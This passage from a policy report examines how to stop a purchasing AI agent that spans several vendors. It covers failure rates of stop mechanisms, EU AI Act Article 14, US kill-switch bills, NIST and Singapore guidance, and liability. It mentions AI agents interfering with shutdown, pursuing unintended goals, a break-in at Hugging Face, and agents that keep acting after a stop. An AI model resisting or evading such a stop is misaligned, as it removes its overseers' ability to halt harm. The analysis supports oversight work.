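If a stop has to work at four vendors, and each vendor's stop independently works 99% of the time, about one stop in 25 would leave something running. For the whole system to reach 99%, each vendor's stop would have to work about 99.75% of the time, failing once in 400 attempts instead of once in 100.

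Real failures are often not independent, since one broken login service can block the commands to all four companies. This makes little difference to the chance of stopping everything, which would be 99% if all four parts always failed together and 96% if they never did.

A backup control helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the control it backs up. Either the tool gateway or bank D can block a payment, so a payment gets through only if both fail. If each fails 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 stops when the failures are independent, but once in 100 when they all come from a login that both commands depend on. Testing the gateway and the bank separately wouldn't reveal this problem. The company would have to switch off the login service during a drill and see whether the operator can still stop payments.

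## What do laws and official guidance require?

The company can run drills on its own systems, but it can't make vendor C join a drill or obey a stop command unless a contract or law requires vendor C to. Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. The EU AI Act does, but its "stop button" rule probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it.

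| Phrase | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "as appropriate and proportionate" (from the opening words of Article 14(4)) | Oversight functions that suit the system and its risks | How much a simple system may leave out |
| "intervene in the operation" or "interrupt" | A way to change what the system is doing or to halt it | Whether offering only one of the two is enough |
| "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | A deliberate action by a person, which could be a software command | How fast it must work, and whether the person gets confirmation |
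| "come to a halt in a safe state" | A halt that doesn't itself cause harm | What counts as safe, which the Act doesn't define |

The last phrase is the most demanding. Stopping the agent halfway through the change of packaging supplier would be quick but arguably wouldn't leave it in a safe state. The clause doesn't require a rollback or mention other agents, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's rule on stopping machines that work together.

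*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It is also generally high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and the administration of justice but not buying packaging.

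The classification depends on what a system is for, not on how much it can do unsupervised. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Article 14 would not require a stop button for an agent with that job, however much money it lost.

The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. An amendment that the EU's member states approved in June 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

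### Who must build the stop, and who must use it?

If the company also had the agent choose temporary warehouse workers, the agent would probably become high-risk, because hiring is one of the eight areas. The Act would then divide the duties between a provider and a deployer.

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must build the stop function. The deployer uses the system in its own work and must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that unfairly rejects older applicants could trigger this duty, but one that pays a fraudster probably would not, because the company's money isn't a protected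 interest.

With several vendors, it can be hard to tell who the provider is:

- If vendor A sells the agent for hiring, vendor A is the provider and the company is the deployer.
- If vendor A sells a general office agent and the company gives it the hiring task, the company becomes the provider as well. It then has to ensure that a stop works in a harness it doesn't control.
- Vendor B, which supplies a general-purpose model, has separate duties, such as documenting the model. None of them gives the operator a stop command.
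- Vendor C may count as a supplier to the high-risk system if its agent books transport for the new workers. The provider then needs a written agreement with vendor C that covers technical access and other assistance.

In the second case, vendor A normally has to give the company reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will probably specify this, since it takes only one sentence in the terms of service.

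The written agreement with vendor C would be a good place to include a right to stop its agent. This approach works for suppliers the provider knows in advance, but not for a carrier's agent that vendor C's agent finds on its own while running.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the assumptions that a system has clear limits and that the companies involved have separate roles. Agents make both assumptions less reliable and widen the gaps in what model suppliers, system providers and deployers know. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay action. For the hiring agent, the provider would be responsible for providing a stop button and the deployer for using it. If each vendor's own part worked as specified but vendor C's agent kept running after a stop at vendor A, it isn't clear that anyone would have broken the Act.

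### Seven instruments out of forty

The EU is unusual in having a binding rule. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The count is only a rough guide, because it gives an EU regulation covering 27 countries the same weight as a voluntary framework.

None of the forty gives a complete account of three things that the purchasing company would need to know:

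- how to coordinate a stop, for example whether vendor A must tell vendor C;
- what to preserve, such as the logs and the list of unfinished orders;
- when the system may start again, and who decides.

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks from agents, but Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a halt. State laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. When the federal government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

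### Three bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress responded in 2026 with several bills. Three of them deal directly with stopping AI systems.

| Bill | Who could order a stop | What they could stop | Help for the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The most powerful AI systems, or single accounts and uses | Indirect, because vendor B might need tools that can suspend one account |
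| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that developed the model | Advanced models sold in the United States | Little |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody new, but organisations would get guidance on cutting off agents | Agents on an organisation's own systems | The most, if vendors adopt the resulting standards |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others, earns at least $500 million a year from it, and uses technology that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Vendor B might meet these tests. So might a very large vendor A, because the definition includes companies that build another developer's model into their own system.

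Each of these companies would have to be able to stop the model's replies, cut off users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown, pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which grew out of a test.

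An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary orders a step in proportion to the incident.
2. As soon as practicable, the company saves the model and its records, notifies the affected operators and users where it can, carries out the order and confirms that it has done so.
3. The Secretary checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
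5. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that officials would get no access to its servers.

The bill handles confirmation and evidence preservation better than most existing rules do. But it sets no conditions for lifting an order, and an operator couldn't invoke the bill. Even if the Secretary chose to act against the purchasing agent, vendor B could suspend only the account it knows, which might be the one vendor A uses for all its customers.

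The harness might also switch to another model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works. That may be true when an agent's harness could be anywhere, but bank D can block the purchasing agent's payments without finding its harness.

The AI Emergency Button Act would give the government a smaller role. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says it would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked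 whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because he feared further delay. The objection blocked only the fast procedure, and Tom Kean introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. A developer's kill switch wouldn't help the purchasing company, because the developer would have no reason to withdraw a whole model over one customer's invoices.

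The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the three that focuses on organisations that use agents. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, write guidance on finding, identifying and monitoring agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance would also cover how to revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

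An inventory of agents and a tested way to revoke their access would help the company with its own part of the system. Vendor C's agent runs on the vendor's servers, so it might not appear in the company's inventory. The bill would cover that agent only if NIST's standards included a way for one organisation to send a stop command to another.

Other bills target developers or the market for agents. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

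None of these bills had become law by early October 2026. The House was not due back until after the November elections, which left little time to pass them before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

Official guidance covers more kinds of agent than the laws do, but it is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations have a way to override or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, and assign responsibility for doing so. The UK's NCSC gives similar advice.

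The broadest agreement comes from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It lists interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent, as the eighth principle, separately from human oversight, the tenth. The list also includes traceable identity, which an operator needs to know which agent to stop, and auditability, which the operator needs to know what the agent has done.

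Bengio and colleagues spread responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source maintainers, arguing that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone. This fits the purchasing agent, but it is hard to turn into duties. If four companies share responsibility for a stop, each may wait for the others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the principles are easier to put into practice than others, and that multi-agent systems and their supply chains are still a subject of research.

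### Who pays for what the agent has already done?

Ordinary law, rather than rules on stopping agents, mostly governs the actions an agent has already completed. A company is usually still bound by an order that its software placed. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The purchasing company should therefore expect to pay for the £200 of labels that the supplier wouldn't take back.

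The company could try to recover the money from vendor A, but vendors often limit their liability in their contracts. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, won't help because only individuals can claim under them. In practice, the company will bear the cost of an incomplete rollback unless it has negotiated better terms.

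### Should the law make vendors accept a stop?

Perez wants the law to require everyone who can halt an agent to maintain that ability. He would add an emergency power to order the companies that run the infrastructure to stop an agent, and backup arrangements that don't depend on AI in case a stop fails. In the example, vendors A, B and C and bank D would each have their own duty.

The best argument for a duty is that contracts don't protect everyone. The purchasing company may have no contract with vendor C, and the farmer whose yard keeps filling with packaging has no contract with anyone. A small company also has to accept a large model supplier's standard terms.

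Since 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required investment firms to have a kill function that cancels all their waiting orders at once, and exchanges to be able to do this for a firm that can't. This is a legal precedent for one kind of override between companies, though such a requirement is easier to impose on exchanges, which regulators license, than on agent vendors.

Some supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act make a commercial argument. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers from those who can't. If so, vendors would have a good reason to build the controls without a law. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, but the figure still suggests that customers don't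 yet strongly demand these controls.

The main argument against a duty is that no adequate standard exists for the law to require. Vendor C could obey a law that made it accept A2A's cancel command and still let its agent book another lorry. A law that prescribed today's messages would also soon be outdated, because the protocols are still changing. Such a law would also give every vendor another channel to protect against forged messages.

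Paul's objection about scope is also good. A duty that covered all AI would include search engines and prescription software that only give advice, and the answer is often the only thing a person could stop in those systems.

Procurement avoids some of these problems. A government or a large company can demand a working stop in its next contract, test it, and change the demand a year later. Vendors that build the function for one big customer will probably offer it to others. But procurement is slow, affects only vendors that want the business, and doesn't help the farmer.

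A narrow duty would combine the advantages of both. It would apply only to vendors whose agents can spend money, make bookings or change records for somebody else. Once such a vendor receives a genuine stop from the customer whose work it is doing, it would have to refuse new actions and report accurately whether the work has ended. The vendor would have to owe this duty to the customer at the start of the delegation chain, even without a contract between them, because otherwise the duty would add little to existing contracts. The law could leave the message format to standards bodies. Contracts should settle time limits, rollback and the bill for cancelled lorries, because these vary too much from job to job for a statute.
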